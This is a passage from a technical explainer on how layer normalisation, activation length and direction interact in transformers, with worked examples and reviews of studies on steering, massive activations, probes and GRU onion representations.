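If aᵢ is nearly parallel to bᵢ, and bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to aⱼ, then aᵢ and aⱼ must be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives both limits for an error of at most 0.01.

| Longest vector allowed (L) | Cosine of aᵢ and bᵢ, at least | Cosine of aᵢ and aⱼ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
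| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no limit |

When the vectors have lengths of at most 1, each feature has practically a single direction, and different features are nearly perpendicular. These constraints weaken quickly as the maximum length, L, grows. When L is 2, the two vectors for one feature can be 76 degrees apart, and different features can have almost the same direction.

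When the reading is exact, the product of the lengths of aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), so we need both lengths to find the angle. We can't infer anything about the angle from the length of aᵢ alone, because we can double aᵢ and halve bᵢ without changing the reading or the angle.

This applies to sparse autoencoders, where the encoder vector that calculates a feature's coefficient often points in a different direction from the feature's dictionary vector. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which of the two is the feature's true vector. Under their result, the encoder vector can be the right one for reading the feature and the dictionary vector the right one for representing it. Suppose the dictionary vector has length 1 and the encoder recovers the coefficient exactly without a bias. The inner product of the two vectors is then 1, so if the encoder vector has length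 2, they must be 60 degrees apart.

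## What layer normalisation does to length

A researcher can choose among inner products, but a transformer's own calculations include one measure of length. Before processing an activation, a layer divides it by a number that reflects its size, so the layer's weights always receive vectors of a standard length. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced this step to make training faster.

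### The two formulas

For an activation h with d entries, LayerNorm first calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries. It then replaces each entry hᵢ with

γᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

The network learns a gain γᵢ and a bias βᵢ for each coordinate during training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. In its usual form, their RMSNorm replaces hᵢ with

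γᵢhᵢ/rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d

In their experiments it performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent.

The vector h = (7, 7, −1, −1) has mean 3, standard deviation 4 and rms 5. So with all gains at 1 and all biases at 0, LayerNorm gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and RMSNorm gives (1.4, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2). Both outputs have length 2, which is √d for d = 4. Doubling h also doubles its mean, standard deviation and rms, so the outputs stay the same. Any other positive multiplier cancels in the same way.

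The cancellation is slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant to the mean square before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. The mean square of the entries of h is 25, so the constant has a negligible effect here. If h were 5,000 times shorter, its mean square would equal the constant, and RMSNorm's output would be 71 per cent of its usual length.

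### Why length matters despite normalisation

Each transformer layer contains two modules: attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In the standard arrangement, called pre-norm, each module reads a normalised copy of the activation and adds its output to the original:

h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

F stands for either module. The skip connection carries h forward unchanged, so it preserves the length that normalisation removes from the copy. Doubling h leaves F's output the same, but that output is now added to a vector twice as long. An output of length 5 perpendicular to h turns an activation of length 20 by 14 degrees and one of length 40 by 7 degrees.

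*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) uses small transformers to illustrate the role of the skip connection. A model with normalised attention and no skip connections easily learned to ignore the scale of its input. In a full transformer, the skip connection made the result depend on scale again. Training partly compensated for this by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to.

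*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives a general limit on how far a module that reads only normalised vectors can turn a vector h in one update. The module's output has a maximum length, B. If h is longer than B, the update can turn it by at most arcsin(B/‖h‖), which roughly halves when ‖h‖ doubles.

Researchers were trying to explain a fault in Textual Inversion, a method that teaches an image generator a new subject, such as a particular dog, by learning one input vector for it. The learned vectors often had lengths above 20, while those of ordinary words had lengths of about 0.4. A prompt for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat might then produce the dog without the hat. Each block of attention and feed-forward network in the text encoder turned the activations for these long vectors by 21 degrees on average,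 compared with 34 degrees for vectors that the researchers had learned at an ordinary length.

That gap is much smaller than a fiftyfold difference in length would suggest. A likely reason is that the lengths become similar early. Turning an activation of length 20 by 21 degrees takes an update at least 7 long, and a few updates of that size would make a vector of length 0.4 about as long as the other one. The two kinds of vector also had different directions, so length may not explain the whole gap.

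### Normalising before, after or on both sides

The first transformers used post-norm, which normalises the sum instead of the copy:

h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

In a post-norm model with gains of 1 and biases of 0, every activation has length √d after each module. With 4,096 dimensions, this length is 64, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 there turns any token's activation by about 4.5 degrees. To calculate the angle in a pre-norm model, one has to measure the activation's length, ‖h‖, at the layer and token in question.

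A newer arrangement, peri-norm, normalises the input and the output of each module but leaves the sum alone:

h_new = h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

The open models Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use it. The skip connection still preserves the length of h, but the gain and bias of the second normalisation limit the length of each update. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that the average size of a coordinate can then grow at most linearly with depth, whereas their limit for a typical pre-norm model is exponential. A pre-norm model can stay below that limit, as their own trained GPT-2 XL did.

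### How far an added vector turns an activation

Suppose we add a concept vector v to an activation h, and the angle between them is φ. We can split v into a part along h, of length ‖v‖cos φ, and a part perpendicular to h, of length ‖v‖sin φ. The new activation extends ‖h‖ + ‖v‖cos φ in the old direction and ‖v‖sin φ to the side, so it has turned by an angle ψ with

tan ψ = ‖v‖sin φ / (‖h‖ + ‖v‖cos φ)

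RMSNorm removes the change in length, so only the change in direction reaches the next module. The table gives ψ for a concept vector of length 5.

| Angle between v and h (φ) | ‖h‖ = 20 | ‖h‖ = 40 | ‖h‖ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 30° | 5.9° | 3.2° | 0.7° |
| 60° | 10.9° | 5.8° | 1.2° |
| 90° | 14.0° | 7.1° | 1.4° |
| 120° | 13.9° | 6.6° | 1.3° |

The same vector v of length 5 can turn an activation h by 14 degrees or not at all, depending on the length of h and the angle between the two. So ‖v‖ alone doesn't determine how much adding v will change what the next module reads. The turn ψ is largest when v and h are slightly more than 90 degrees apart, where sin ψ = ‖v‖/‖h‖. Kim and colleagues derived this limit for a module's update, and it applies here because the geometry is the same whether a module or a researcher adds the vector.

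A vector parallel to h has no immediate effect, but it makes the activation longer, so later updates turn it less.

In the steering example from the first section, we added 4v = (1.2, 1.6) to h = (12, 5), which raised the projection on the concept's direction from 11.2 to 13.2, or by 18 per cent. The angle between h and v was only about 30 degrees, and the addition turned the activation by 3.9 degrees. After RMSNorm, the projection rises from 1.22 to 1.26, or by 4 per cent, because most of the increase in the raw projection came from making the activation longer.

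When v is short compared with h, RMSNorm's output changes by approximately

(v − the part of v along h) / rms(h)

*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the full derivative of LayerNorm, which has the same form after mean subtraction. If h is ten times longer, the same small change to h changes the output by a tenth as much.

Kim and colleagues tested this with the position vectors that their text encoder adds to each token's input vector to mark its place in the sentence. They trained a classifier to recover the position from the first LayerNorm output, and it was always right for ordinary tokens. They then multiplied a token's input vector by up to 16 without changing the position vector. Accuracy fell rapidly once the input vector was longer than usual for the encoder, because the position vector then changed the direction of the sum too little for the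 classifier to detect.

The added vector v also stays in the residual stream, where its effect on later modules depends on its length relative to the activation's length at that point. If v has length 5 and is perpendicular to an activation of length 20, adding it turns the activation by 14 degrees. If other updates perpendicular to v have since lengthened the activation to 80, v accounts for a turn of only 3.6 degrees, unless the layers in between have amplified the concept.

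### Mean subtraction and the learned gain

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from every entry and then applies RMSNorm, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change LayerNorm's output. For example, adding (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2, to h = (7, 7, −1, −1) gives (8, 8, 0, 0). LayerNorm still gives (1, 1, −1, −1), but RMSNorm's output changes to (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) because the activation has turned by 8 degrees.

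In a LayerNorm model, we should therefore subtract from each of v and h the mean of its own entries before calculating lengths and angles. For this h, the relevant length is that of (4, 4, −4, −4), which is 8 instead of 10. Subtracting the mean barely shortens a randomly oriented vector in 4,096 dimensions, but a concept vector isn't randomly oriented and could lose more, and checking takes little computation.

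The gain multiplies each coordinate by its own factor after the division, so turning the vector by the same angle in different directions can change a module's input by different amounts. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured gains in a language model with 51 million parameters. At one layer, the median gain was about 1.25, but the coordinate with the largest activation had a gain of 0.69. A small change along that coordinate therefore reached the next module at 55 per cent of the size of the same change along a typical coordinate.

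If we included the gain in the measure of length, by multiplying v by it coordinate by coordinate, the same v would have a different length for each module that reads it, because every normalisation step has its own gain. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) multiplies the gain into the weights that follow it, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The gain then counts as part of how a module reads the activation, and the normalisation itself treats all coordinates alike.

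### The unit of length is arbitrary

Li and Shen also describe a change to a pre-norm model that alters all its internal lengths without affecting its behaviour. The change multiplies everything the model writes into the residual stream by a positive number c, including the initial token and position vectors and the output weights and biases of every attention module and feed-forward network.

The first activation is now c·h. Normalisation removes the c, so the first module performs the same calculation as before. Its output weights are c times as large, so it adds c times its old update, and the new activation is c times the old one. The same happens at every later module. The final normalisation before the unembedding removes c again, so the model gives every next token the same probability as before, apart from the tiny effect of the stabilising constant.

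| Quantity | Original model | After multiplying all writes by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation | 20 | 200 |
| Length of a difference of means | 5 | 50 |
| Length of a probe's weight vector | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Angle between activation and concept vector | 90° | 90° |
| Turn after adding the difference of means | 14° | 14° |
| Difference of means divided by activation length | 0.25 | 0.25 |

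The difference of means and the probe's weight vector change as they did in the earlier example of stretching all activations tenfold, but here the two columns describe networks that behave identically.

Raw lengths therefore can't be compared between models. If a refusal vector has length 50 in one model and length 5 in another, the unit may just be smaller in the first model. The unit doesn't affect ratios of lengths within one model, cosines, the discriminability index d′, or the product of a probe's weights and the difference of means.

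The argument works only if we multiply all the writes by the same number. Scaling a single layer's output would change how far that layer turns the activation. Li (2026) similarly cautions in a preliminary report, *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, that a network is only approximately insensitive to the scale of a single weight matrix, partly because of skip connections. The unit is equally arbitrary in post-norm and peri-norm models, but to change it we also have to scale the gains and biases of the normalisation steps that write to the residual stream.

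Within one model, the skip connection usually passes h on without rescaling it, which keeps the unit of length the same from layer to layer. *u-μP* (2024), a scheme for keeping numbers in a network at a convenient size, shows that this is a convention. It puts multipliers on the skip connections and module outputs, which divide the residual stream by a different number at each depth but leave the final activation unchanged up to a constant factor. It is therefore worth checking that a model's skip connections have no such multipliers before comparing raw lengths across its layers.

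A model's unit of length depends partly on its training. McClendon and colleagues continued training their small model from one checkpoint with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. They followed one token whose activation was unusually large. Without weight decay, the typical size of the activation's coordinates kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 per cent over the period they compared, even at a constant learning rate. A concept vector could therefore become shorter during training with weight decay even if the model handled the concept as well as before.

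### Why the Euclidean length is special

The earlier argument that a model's output doesn't favour any inner product relied on stretching coordinates by different amounts and adjusting the unembedding vectors to match. This works after the last normalisation, but not in the residual stream. The activations (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so RMSNorm divides them by the same number. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1/2, they become (12, 1.5) and (9, 2), with lengths 12.1 and 9.2, and RMSNorm divides them by different numbers. Fixed weights in the next layer can't undo this, because the correction depends on the input.

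Rotating an activation doesn't change its Euclidean length, so rotation and RMSNorm can be applied in either order with the same result, once the gain has been moved into the next weights (*ARO*, 2026). The weights that read from the residual stream can then absorb the rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) credits this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues and extends it to LayerNorm by treating mean subtraction as a separate step.

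RMSNorm keeps the same form under a linear change of coordinates only if the change rotates, reflects, or rescales every axis by the same factor. These changes all preserve Euclidean angles and the ratios between Euclidean lengths, which is a good reason to use Euclidean length for activations in the residual stream and for calculating how far an added vector turns them. In a LayerNorm model, the same applies after subtracting the mean.

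Layer normalisation is a weak reason to treat the Euclidean length of a concept vector v as a measure of its importance. Two vectors of length 5 that are both perpendicular to the activation h turn it equally far when added to it, but one turn may change the next module's output a lot while the other leaves it unchanged. At the last layer, the inner product based on the spread of the unembedding vectors measures this effect, while the Euclidean length of the activation determines what RMSNorm divides by.

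### Massive activations

The division by ‖h‖ applies to everything in the residual stream. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the score of every possible next token as a sum over the outputs of all modules, in which the final normalisation scales each output by the same factor. Anything that makes the activation much longer therefore shrinks the contributions of everything else.

In extreme cases, a few coordinates in a language model have values up to 100,000 times larger than others (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). In LLaMA-2-7B, these large values occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and stayed nearly the same whatever the text was about. Other tokens attend heavily to these positions, which researchers call attention sinks.

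Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, so its length is 64. Adding a perpendicular concept vector of length 5 turns it by 4.5 degrees. If the activation has one further coordinate, perpendicular to the concept vector, with the value 1,000, its length is 1,002 and the same addition turns it by only 0.3 degrees. After normalisation, the ordinary coordinates are also about 16 times smaller than they would be without the large one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the result of normalising such an activation as a sparse vector that is nearly constant across inputs.

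A single coordinate can account for most of an activation's squared length. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a peak activation length of 727 and a peak coordinate of 643 in Pythia-410M, an open model built for research. If both belong to the same activation, that coordinate accounts for 78 per cent of the squared length. In a version of the model with an extra gate on the output of attention, the peaks fell to 187 and 157.

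Two studies from October 2026 examine how massive activations form. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied trained models as they processed text. They traced the massive activations to one feed-forward network in each model, and to a single coordinate of that network's input. When this coordinate is large enough, or in some models small enough, the network's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its output weights. Those columns already have a few very large entries, as a massive activation does.

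McClendon and colleagues studied how massive activations develop during training, using their own small models and saved checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that chance determines which coordinates carry these activations. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed shared none of their three largest coordinates. Coordinate numbers from one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even if the two have the same architecture. In the default Pythia-410M run, the three largest coordinates were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

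Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the three coordinates' share of the squared length at the sink token rose from 55 to 99 per cent. By the end, the other coordinates together had only a tenth of the activation's length. Any concept represented in them is limited to that tenth, and adding a vector there can barely change the activation's direction.

The size of massive activations depends on weight decay. In the 51-million-parameter model, their peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak. Without any decay, they didn't peak within the period studied.

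Massive activations may be useful during training because of how normalisation affects gradients, which determine how each weight changes. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that the gradient passing back through RMSNorm shrinks at least in proportion to 1/rms(h) in the worst case. A token that many later tokens attend to also accumulates gradients from all of them, and a long activation keeps their total small. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time. The size of the gradient multiplied by the rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the gradient depended on the length of the whole activation. They ran this test only on their small model, where removing the largest coordinate changed the rms by 5 per cent, so their results may not carry over to models in which a few coordinates account for almost the entire length.

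Massive activations can distort several of the measurements described so far. If 99 tokens have activations of length 60 and one has an activation of length 6,000, the average length is 119, about twice that of a typical token. Anyone comparing the length of a concept vector with the length of activations should therefore use the median activation length or leave out sink tokens.

A few massive coordinates can also dominate the length of a difference of means. A massive coordinate cancels if it has the same value in both sets. But if one set of 100 activations includes a sink token with a coordinate of 1,000 and the other doesn't, that token alone adds 10 to the difference, twice the length of a concept vector of length 5. Even when both sets contain only sink tokens, a 1 per cent difference in a coordinate of 1,000 also adds 10. Recalculating ‖s‖ without the few largest coordinates shows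 how much of its length comes from them.

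## Testing whether a concept is carried by direction or by length

Doubling an activation doubles its projection on a concept's direction but leaves its cosine with that direction unchanged. Whether the longer activation contains more of the concept depends on whether the network uses length to represent it. Researchers have tested this by training separate probes on the direction and the length of activations, and by moving activations the same distance through a change in either direction or length and measuring the damage. Both tests concern the length of activations, ‖h‖, not the length of a concept vector, ‖v‖, which depends on the method used to construct v.

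### The three-probe test

1. Record activations at one layer and one token position, for examples with and without the concept.
2. Train one linear probe on the raw activations h, another on the unit-length activations h/‖h‖, and a third on the single number ‖h‖.
3. Compare their accuracies on examples held back from training.

If the unit-length probe is as accurate as the raw one, a linear probe gains nothing from length. If the length-only probe beats chance, length contains some information about the concept, although direction may contain it too.

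Token position matters because the first token is often an attention sink with a very long activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much activation lengths vary in models from the Llama and Qwen families. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 per cent of the mean at the last token of the prompt, but 126 to 479 per cent across all prompt tokens. A length-only probe trained on a mixture of positions could therefore mostly be detecting the first token.

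A ridge penalty can also distort the comparison, because it is effectively stronger when activations are shorter. Scaling activations from length 20 to length 1 makes the same penalty 400 times as strong. Choosing the penalty separately for each probe avoids this, as does multiplying the unit-length activations by the average original length.

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the test on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets covering truthful answers (TruthfulQA), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxic comments (CivilComments). The table shows accuracies averaged over the seven models.

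| Dataset | Raw activation | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

The unit-length probe was within 0.9 percentage points of the raw probe in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The length-only probes ranged from 45.2 to 57.9 per cent.

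In the Llama and Qwen models, the match between raw and unit-length probes is weak evidence that direction carries the concept, because lengths at the last token varied so little that dividing by them was almost the same as dividing by a constant. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its lengths varied by 53 per cent. Scaling to unit length lowered probe scores by at most 0.9 points there too, though its raw probes were the weakest, at 58 to 75 per cent.

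All seven length-only probes for TruthfulQA scored above 50 per cent. Length could therefore carry a little information about truthfulness, or about something else that differs between true and false answers. Aparin and Gaintseva used one random seed and two splits of the data, so differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

### What a linear probe on length can miss

A linear probe on a single number can only predict the concept on one side of a threshold. Suppose that activations without the concept all have length 20, while half of those with it have length 15 and the other half have length 25. Length then identifies the concept perfectly, but a logistic probe gives length a weight of zero and performs at chance, because the average length is 20 with or without the concept. Sorting the lengths into bins and predicting the most common class in each bin would reveal the relationship.

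Length can also fail to distinguish opposites. Suppose positive sentiment adds (0, 5) to an activation of (20, 0) and negative sentiment adds (0, −5). Both sums have length 20.6, so length can't separate positive reviews from negative ones, although it could help separate either from neutral text. Truth and falsehood might work the same way. The near-chance results for such pairs therefore don't rule out that length reflects how strongly either one is present.

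The same example shows that length can carry some information about a concept even when the network represents the concept as a direction. Adding any vector perpendicular to an activation makes the activation longer. If neutral activations have an average length of 20, lengths vary by 7 per cent, and adding the concept vector raises the average to 20.6, a probe that uses only length could reach about 59 per cent accuracy.

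Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the length of activations measures how intensely a language model is reasoning. They found that activations in Qwen3 models were longer when the models wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. In their theoretical argument, they assume that reasoning adds a component nearly perpendicular to the rest of the activation, but any concept that adds such a component would increase the length. The two kinds of answer also contain different words, which could affect activation length by themselves.

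Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, calculated across layers, between length and the activity of reasoning features in sparse autoencoders. Both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the network, so anything else that grows with depth would correlate with them too. Still, the comparison between the two kinds of answer suggests that results for truth, sentiment and toxicity, which concern what a text is about, may not apply to what the model is doing.

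An earlier version of the test used a small neural network as the probe, which can detect relationships that a threshold misses. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) replaced either the length or the direction of each sentence vector with a random one, then retrained the probe 50 times. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the original sentence vectors, made by averaging GloVe word vectors, the probe scored 0.948 for sentence length and 0.780 for the depth of the grammatical tree. When only the vectors' lengths were intact, it scored 0.548 and 0.514.

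Averaging may explain the result for sentence length. Averaging more word vectors cancels more of their differences, so longer sentences should tend to have shorter vectors even if the network never learned to store sentence length in the vector's length.

Klubička and Kelleher randomised lengths instead of scaling them to 1 because a vector has more than one kind of length. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have Euclidean length 5, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 7 and 5. After scaling to unit length, these sums are 1.4 and 1, so a probe can still distinguish them. Randomising slightly lowered the score even on a task where length alone gave chance performance. The score for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural fell from 0.811 to 0.806. A small drop may therefore only show that random lengths make direction harder to read.

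### Changing direction or length by the same distance

Probes show what one can read from an activation, but the network may not use that information. To find out what it uses, one can change the activation's length or direction during processing and see how the network's output changes. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, and it isn't obvious how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a 10 per cent increase in length.

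Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, match the changes by Euclidean distance. To move an activation by a distance δ, they either rescale it,

h_new = (1 ± δ/‖h‖) h

or rotate it towards a random direction û perpendicular to h,

h_new = ‖h‖ (cos θ ĥ + sin θ û), where θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Two vectors of length ‖h‖ at an angle θ are a distance ‖h‖√(2 − 2cos θ) apart, and setting this distance equal to δ gives the formula for θ. For an activation of length 20 and δ = 5, rescaling multiplies the activation by 0.75 or 1.25, and rotation turns it by 14.4 degrees.

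Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and uses LayerNorm. They changed the activations of all tokens at each of layers 8 to 15, where typical lengths are 15 to 25. They measured next-token prediction loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Without any change, the loss was 4.107. They also tested subject–verb agreement with 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The unchanged model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 89.5 per cent of pairs.

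| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Agreement, rescaling | Agreement, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At a distance of 1, rotation added 42.9 times as much loss as rescaling. But at a distance of 5, rescaling lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4 points, while rotation lowered it by 1.6. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles, and that length matters more for grammar.

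The loss result is roughly as expected in a pre-norm model, where rescaling an activation changes only how far subsequent updates turn it. The agreement result is harder to explain. At a distance of 5, rotation raised the loss to about 7.9, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,600, compared with 1 in 61 before. But it ranked the right verb above the wrong one almost as often as before. One possible reason is that most of the damage is the same for both sentences in a pair and cancels when they are compared.

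The effects of rescaling on the two sentences in a pair might not cancel so well, because Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten the activations. If one sentence gets longer activations and the other gets shorter ones, their probabilities could differ for reasons unrelated to grammar. Anyone repeating the test should lengthen the activations for both sentences or shorten them for both.

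Each rescaling moves the activations as far as each rotation does, but the total distances differ by later layers. With δ = 5, rescaled activations were 12.7 away from the originals at layer 15, and rotated ones were 35.9 away. Eight independent steps of length 5 would add up to about 14, so the layers seem to have amplified the rotations but not the rescaling. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this accounts for part of the difference in loss.

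### The repair experiments

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja first ran the unmodified model and saved the outputs of its attention modules. They then changed the activations and replaced the attention outputs with the saved ones. If the damage came from disrupted attention, this should undo it. They did the same with the outputs of the LayerNorm steps.

| Restored outputs | Share of rotation damage undone | Share of rescaling damage undone |
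|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They interpret this as evidence for two pathways, one from direction through attention and one from length through LayerNorm. But the two repairs overlap. Attention modules read the outputs of LayerNorm, so restoring those outputs in a layer also restores what the attention and feed-forward modules produce there. Yet the LayerNorm repair undid less of the rotation damage than the attention repair did, which is hard to reconcile with two separate pathways. Neither repair undid more than 30 per cent of either kind of damage.

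The attention result also varied between models. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring attention again undid more of the damage after rotation (23.8 per cent) than after rescaling (2.0 per cent). In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, it undid less after rotation (27.0 per cent) than after rescaling (34.4 per cent).

### Whether length stores grammar

Vardhan and Teja also tested how well three probes could identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe on full activations was 82.3 per cent accurate, the one on direction alone 81.6 per cent and the one on length alone 29.7 per cent, where chance is 16.7 per cent. Direction therefore contains nearly all the information about part of speech that the probes could read, although rescaling did more harm to agreement. They explain this contrast by distinguishing what an activation encodes from how the network uses it.

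A second set of probes, trained at seven different layers, gives weaker support for direction. Accuracy averaged 91.6 per cent on full activations and 79.9 per cent on direction alone. The gap could mean that length carries real information, or it could come from a penalty that wasn't adjusted for unit-length activations. Length-only probes reached only 19 to 20 per cent at layers 8 and 12, two of the layers where the researchers changed the activations.

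Their explanation for the damage to agreement is that length encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between length and depth was 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in length. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁵, but with about 12,000 tokens even a weak correlation is easy to distinguish from zero.

Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. Vardhan and Teja take this as support for their explanation, but rescaling would reduce the correlation more even if the model never used length for grammar. They are correlating length with depth, and rescaling adds random amounts to the length, whereas rotation leaves the length unchanged at the layer where the rotation is applied. If lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5, adding or subtracting 5 at random once would cut any correlation with length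 by more than half.

Each experiment used five random seeds, which varied the random changes to the activations but not the sentences or the trained model. The reported standard errors therefore don't measure how much the results would differ on other text or in another Pythia model. The large difference in agreement at a distance of 5 is unlikely to be noise from the seeds, but it comes from one grammatical rule in one small model.

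### Whether the normaliser explains TinyLlama

The loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. At a distance of 2, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation in that model, whereas rotation did 23 times as much damage as rescaling in Pythia-410M and 33 times as much in OPT-1.3B. Vardhan and Teja suggest the type of normalisation is the likely cause.

The evidence for this is weak because only one model, TinyLlama, uses RMSNorm, and it also differs from the Pythia models in its feed-forward networks, attention and training data. Instruction tuning is a less likely cause, because an instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original.

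There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the normaliser explains the reversal. LayerNorm is mean subtraction followed by RMSNorm, so a LayerNorm model can be turned into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs. This requires subtracting the mean from everything the network writes into the residual stream and moving the gains and biases into the weights that follow. If the mean contributed little to the length of activations, rotation and rescaling would do almost the same damage as before. The normaliser alone therefore can't cause the reversal, although training with RMSNorm might lead a network to use length differently. Training two models that differ only in their normaliser would test that.

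A simpler explanation may be that Vardhan and Teja compared the models at the same absolute distance. A distance of 2 is a 10 per cent change for an activation of length 20 but a 50 per cent change for one of length 4. If an activation is shorter than 2, subtracting 2 from its length reverses its direction. The same problem affects their finding that the gap between rotation and rescaling widens in a larger model, from 23 times in Pythia-410M to 57 times in Pythia-1.4B. The gap also widens within Pythia-410M when the distance gets smaller, so it could be wider in the larger model just because the activations there are longer. Setting the distance δ to a fixed share of each activation's length would remove this ambiguity.

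### Onion representations

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case of a network that stores information by magnitude, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols and then repeat them in order. GRUs read one token at a time and carry all information from earlier tokens in a single state vector. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 entries in that vector repeated 95 to 100 per cent of the sequences exactly.

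The smallest networks gave each symbol roughly one direction and used the scale of that vector to record its position. Csordás and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model in which each token is added at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Let the symbols a and b have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sequence a, b, a then becomes

h = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

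This vector is closest in direction to a, so the network outputs a and subtracts (1, 0). The remainder, (0.16, 0.4), is closest to b. Subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (0.16, 0), which is a again. The method works because the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the scale of the current one. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

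To test whether the trained networks work this way, researchers tried to replace one token in the state vector and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They compared three methods. The first assumed that each position has its own set of directions, and the second assumed that each pair of neighbouring tokens does. The third, the onion method, added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled according to the token's position. The table shows how often each method worked.

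| Entries in the state vector | Directions per position | Directions per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion method worked in the two smallest networks. Removing the exponential decay from its scale reduced its accuracy to 21 per cent. But the method also worked in large networks that have separate directions for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence also depends on the failure of the other two methods. The onion method learned a separate scale for each entry of the state vector, so position can affect direction somewhat, unlike in the toy model.

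Probing supported these results. In networks with a 64-entry state vector, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences from that vector and a small neural network recovered 4 per cent. A probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97 per cent. The onion representation also depended on how the network produced its answer. A linear probe recovered 89 per cent of sequences from networks of the same size that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat the sequence without receiving their own previous output.

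Small networks probably use this solution because they are short of space. Storing any of 30 symbols in any of nine positions as separate directions takes 270 directions, while an onion needs only 30. However, the network can't read a token in the middle without first removing the larger ones, and later tokens have very small scales. In the toy model, the ninth token's scale is 0.0007.

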